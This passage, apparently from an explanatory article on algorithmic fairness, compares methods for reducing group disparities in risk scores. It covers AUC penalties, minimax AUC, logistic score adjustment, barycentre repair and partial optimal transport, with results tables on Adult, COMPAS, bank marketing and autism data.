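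σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A pair in badly wrong order counts for almost 0, a tie for one half and a pair in clearly correct order for almost 1. Researchers call such a stand-in a surrogate. The training then maximises

overall AUC − λ × |difference between two chosen AUCs|

where λ sets the price of unfairness.

Unlike AUC, the surrogate depends on how far apart the scores are. A correctly ordered pair counts for 0.52 if its scores differ by 0.1 and for 0.95 if they differ by 3. Stretching one group's scores can therefore change the surrogate gap without changing the AUC gap, so researchers need to check the AUCs themselves after training.

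Vogel and colleagues trained small neural networks on the Adult income data and on COMPAS. For Adult, they penalised the xAUC disparity between men and women. For COMPAS, they compared Black defendants with everyone else, and penalised the gap in how well the score separates each group's non-reoffenders from all reoffenders. They also tried the pointwise ROC constraints described earlier, which penalise gaps in error rates at a few chosen points among the top scores.

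| | No penalty | AUC penalty | Pointwise penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: overall AUC | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Adult: xAUC disparity | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Adult: gap among high earners | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Adult: gap among low earners | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| COMPAS: overall AUC | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| COMPAS: AUC gap | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| COMPAS: gap among people who did not reoffend | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
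| COMPAS: gap among reoffenders | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The gaps among people with the same label apply at one threshold, the score that a quarter of one group exceeds. Each gap is the difference between a quarter and the share of the other group that exceeds the same score.

On Adult, the AUC penalty worked as designed: the xAUC disparity fell by 0.14 and overall AUC by 0.02. With λ at 0.25, the reduction in disparity counted for 0.035 (0.25 × 0.14), which outweighed the lost AUC. But the gap among top-scoring high earners more than doubled and now favoured women. Low-earning men still scored above low-earning women. These opposite gaps cancel out in the xAUC disparity, so it came close to zero while both remained.

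On COMPAS, the AUC penalty also removed nearly all of the disparity at the top of the scale. The original gaps for the two labels were about the same size and, as in other analyses of COMPAS, probably ran in the same direction. The disparity was therefore close to a shift of one group's scores relative to the other's, which a model can correct for both labels at once. On Adult, the gap was large among low earners and small among high earners, so no single shift could close both.

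The pointwise penalty reduced both gaps on Adult but left an xAUC disparity of 0.07, because it acted only on the top scores. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, the disparity was 0.14 with this penalty and 0.13 without any penalty. The AUC penalty reduced that disparity to 0.05, but in the results table the gap among top-scoring subscribers grew from 0.04 to 0.37. The 0.37 may be unreliable, since the paper's discussion describes the subscribers' scores as roughly equal after the change.

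### Training for the worst of the four AUCs

Training can also bring a gap penalty to zero by making the better-served group worse off. *Minimax AUC Fairness* (Yang, Ko and colleagues, 2022) instead maximises the smallest of four AUCs, two within groups and two across them. Each AUC is first weighted by its share of all pairs, which makes the initial objective the overall AUC. After each small training step, the algorithm multiplies each weight by e^(η × loss), where the loss is the surrogate error on that AUC's pairs and η is a small constant, then rescales the weights to sum to one. This shifts weight towards the pairs the model ranks worst.

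Yang and colleagues include all four AUCs because it may not be enough for the two within-group AUCs to equal each other and the two cross-group AUCs to equal each other. In their hiring example, both within-group AUCs are 0.8 and both cross-group AUCs are 0.6, so a qualified woman outranks an unqualified woman 80 percent of the time but an unqualified man only 60 percent of the time. This is probably rare. If the scores in all four sets are normal with the same spread, equality within each pair of AUCs implies that all four are equal. This is because the two within-group differences in means add up to the same total as the two cross-group differences.

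A more practical reason comes from an experiment on the Adult dataset in which the model was trained on only one kind of AUC at a time. Improving the worst cross-group AUC made the two cross-group AUCs roughly equal but did not guarantee a smaller within-group gap. Training on the within-group AUCs alone narrowed both gaps only slightly.

The advantage over a simple penalty was modest. Across 25 runs on each of four data sets, Yang and colleagues compared their method with the cross-group penalty of Vogel and colleagues. The table gives the overall AUC and the ratio of the smallest of the four AUCs to the largest, which would ideally be 1:

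| Data set | Overall AUC, penalty | Overall AUC, minimax | Ratio, penalty | Ratio, minimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.894 | 0.901 | 0.950 | 0.953 |
| Bank marketing | 0.912 | 0.907 | 0.836 | 0.858 |
| COMPAS | 0.738 | 0.741 | 0.939 | 0.961 |
| Credit card default | 0.763 | 0.767 | 0.952 | 0.968 |

On Adult, the ratios differ by only 0.003, about one standard deviation across runs. The minimax method did preserve accuracy well there, compared with the AUC of 0.902 from training for overall AUC alone.

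Maximising the minimum AUC works only if that AUC can rise. In the earlier case where B's members really had a 0.4 or 0.6 chance of repaying, no score could give B an AUC above 0.60. The algorithm would keep moving weight to B's pairs without any benefit to B, and errors in ranking everyone else would count less and less.

### Adjusting one group's scores after training

A company that cannot retrain its model can still transform the scores. Kallus and Zhou tried this in 2019 with a logistic function that they applied only to the group with the lower cross-group AUC:

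new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(αs − 2)))

For Black defendants in COMPAS, the α between 0 and 5 that made the xAUC disparity smallest was 4.70. That value turns a score of 0.3 into 0.36, 0.5 into 0.59 and 0.7 into 0.78.

| COMPAS | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| xAUC of Black defendants who did not reoffend | 0.604 | 0.724 |
| xAUC of white defendants who did not reoffend | 0.813 | 0.716 |
| Overall AUC | 0.743 | 0.730 |

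The function is increasing, so neither within-group AUC changed. The lower cross-group AUC rose by 0.120 and the higher one fell by 0.097, but the overall AUC dropped because it weights each kind of pair by how common it is. Black defendants must have made up a larger share of reoffenders than of non-reoffenders, which made the pairs that lost accuracy more common than the pairs that gained it.

The overall AUC also changed little on the other data sets. It fell from 0.798 to 0.779 on the German credit data and from 0.905 to 0.902 on Adult, and it rose from 0.771 to 0.772 on the Framingham heart data. The loss of calibration is a more serious concern. The original COMPAS model was well calibrated in both groups, so a Black defendant who had a 50 percent chance of not reoffending received an adjusted score of 59 percent. Kallus and Zhou doubted that adjustment was appropriate and presented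 the results mainly to show how much the scores would have to be distorted to equalize the xAUCs.

### Moving both groups to a common distribution

Methods based on optimal transport reduce the distance between the groups' distributions directly. The usual target is the Wasserstein barycentre, the distribution with the smallest average squared Wasserstein-2 distance from the groups, weighted by their size. At each rank u, its score is a weighted average of the groups' scores at that rank:

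Q(u) = w_A Q_A(u) + w_B Q_B(u)

where w_A and w_B are the groups' shares of the population. To repair a person's score, the analyst finds its rank within the person's own group and replaces it with the barycentre's score at that rank. A higher rank never receives a lower score, so the order within each group stays the same.

In the running example, the groups are equally large and 25 points apart at every rank, so each group moves 12.5 points towards the other. The lowest scores, 30 in A and 5 in B, both become 17.5. The two groups then have the same scores for both labels, so every disparity between them is zero, and the overall AUC rises from 0.859 to 0.9375.

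The repair requires knowing each person's group at the time of prediction. It lowers a score of 40 to 27.5 for a member of A but raises a score of 41 to 53.5 for a member of B. A formula that used only the score could not do both. This is a legal obstacle where the law forbids lenders to treat applicants differently because of their group.

The result is also much worse when base rates differ. Take the earlier example in which everyone who repays scores 80 and everyone who defaults scores 20, but 75 percent of A and 25 percent of B repay. The score is perfect and satisfies separation. The barycentre of two equally large groups has a quarter of its people at 20, half at 50 and a quarter at 80. If the repair splits ties at random, two thirds of A's good borrowers fall to 50, and two thirds of B's defaulters rise to 50:

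| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein-1 distance, everyone | 30 points | 0 |
| Wasserstein-1 distance, good borrowers | 0 | 20 points |
| Within-group AUCs | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| xAUC of A's good borrowers | 1 | 0.78 |
| xAUC of B's good borrowers | 1 | 1 |
| Overall AUC | 1 | 0.875 |

Achieving independence has raised the xAUC disparity from zero to 0.22. The within-group AUCs do not change, because the repair preserves the order within each group. Repairing good borrowers and defaulters separately would preserve separation, but when the lender calculates the score, nobody knows who will repay. Past outcomes are available during training, so a method such as *findr*, the 2026 approach to credit models mentioned earlier, can penalise distances among people with the same outcome.

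### Penalising only the difference in means

A simpler way to pursue independence is to penalise the difference between the groups' average scores during training. In 2023, Han and colleagues re-evaluated this method with measures that compare whole distributions. On the Adult dataset, the penalty cut the difference between men's and women's average scores from 25.9 to 1.3 percentage points, and accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. But ABPC, the area between the groups' density curves, fell only from 98.6 to 80.6 percent, on a scale that runs to 200 percent.

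ABPC can exaggerate small differences, but acceptance rates also show that much of the disparity remained. At a threshold of 0.5, the gap in these rates fell from 21.8 to 15.6 percentage points. The average scores were almost equal only because gaps at other thresholds were in the opposite direction.

The penalty worked better elsewhere. The table gives the difference in means and the Wasserstein-1 distance, both in percentage points, for the three other data sets Han and colleagues used, all from American censuses or census surveys:

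| Data set and groups | Difference in means, before and after | Wasserstein-1 distance, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ACS income, gender | 7.97, 1.60 | 7.97, 1.60 |
| ACS income, race | 7.47, 1.66 | 7.47, 2.48 |
| KDD census income, gender | 5.99, 0.86 | 5.99, 1.04 |
| KDD census income, race | 3.73, 0.78 | 3.73, 0.83 |
| ACS employment, gender | 6.73, 0.39 | 7.12, 3.30 |

For ACS income by gender, the two measures were still equal after training, so the smaller difference in means was a real reduction in disparity. The means alone would make employment look like the greater success because, as described earlier, most of the remaining disparity there cancelled out.

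Adversarial training, described earlier, brought the Wasserstein distance below 1 point in all five rows. It lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 4.1 points, compared with 0.1 to 0.9 for the penalty on means. Han and colleagues conclude that researchers have underestimated the tension between fairness and accuracy. Their results do show that equalizing distributions lowers accuracy more than equalizing means, but not how much of that reduction is unavoidable, since a better training method might achieve the same distance with a smaller one.

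### Moving only part of one group's scores

*FairPOT* (2025) combines the two families by using transport to reduce an AUC-based measure. It moves only the top share λ of scores in the group whose positives have the lower cross-group AUC, and leaves the other group's scores unchanged. Each moved score takes the value at the same rank in the other group. The analyst can choose λ to trade off overall AUC against the xAUC disparity.

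In the running example, B is the group to move:

| Share of B's scores moved | xAUC of A's positives | xAUC of B's positives | xAUC disparity | Overall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5625 | 0.4375 | 0.859 |
| Top 25 percent | 1 | 0.6875 | 0.3125 | 0.891 |
| Top 50 percent | 0.9375 | 0.8125 | 0.125 | 0.906 |
| Top 75 percent | 0.9375 | 0.9375 | 0 | 0.9375 |

Moving the top three quarters is enough to eliminate the xAUC disparity. B's two lowest defaulters, at 5 and 15, still score 25 points below their counterparts in A, so the Wasserstein distance among defaulters is 12.5 points. This remaining gap would matter to a lender that priced loans by score, but not to one that only needed to rank good borrowers above defaulters.

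Partial transport preserves the order within a group only if the moved scores go up. Moving the top half of A's scores down to B's level would drop a good borrower from 70 to 45, below a defaulter who stayed at 50. *FairPOT* allows for cases where the group to move has the higher scores. In its tests, reversing the direction made little difference, but some values of λ worsened both the AUC and the disparity.

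The tests used XGBoost models on four data sets, with overall AUCs before adjustment in parentheses: 3,000 simulated people (0.731), 45,211 contacts from a bank's marketing campaign (0.931), 7,214 COMPAS records (0.704) and 43,945 clinical records for predicting autism (0.773). On the first three, *FairPOT* reports a higher AUC for its method at every level of xAUC disparity than for three alternatives, which include Kallus and Zhou's logistic adjustment and a full barycentre repair. On the autism data, the full repair achieved a smaller disparity but lowered the AUC a lot. The recorded rate of autism in those records is 3.1 percent among males and 1.0 percent among females, so forcing the same score distribution on both sexes removes real information about risk.

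These comparisons are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers selected the best trade-offs on the same test data they used to report them. A hospital would have to choose λ in advance.

For the highest-scoring patients in the autism data, *FairPOT* reports that transport improved both partial AUC and fairness compared with the original XGBoost model. But most or all of the gain in partial AUC could have come from retraining. The researchers had first trained a second model specifically for partial AUC, which raised it from 0.633 to 0.749 before they moved any scores.

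Adjustment can also increase a disparity that is already small. With a random forest instead of XGBoost on the autism data, the xAUC disparity was only about 0.01 before adjustment, and most of the alternative methods increased it. *FairPOT* could avoid this by setting λ to zero, which leaves every score unchanged.
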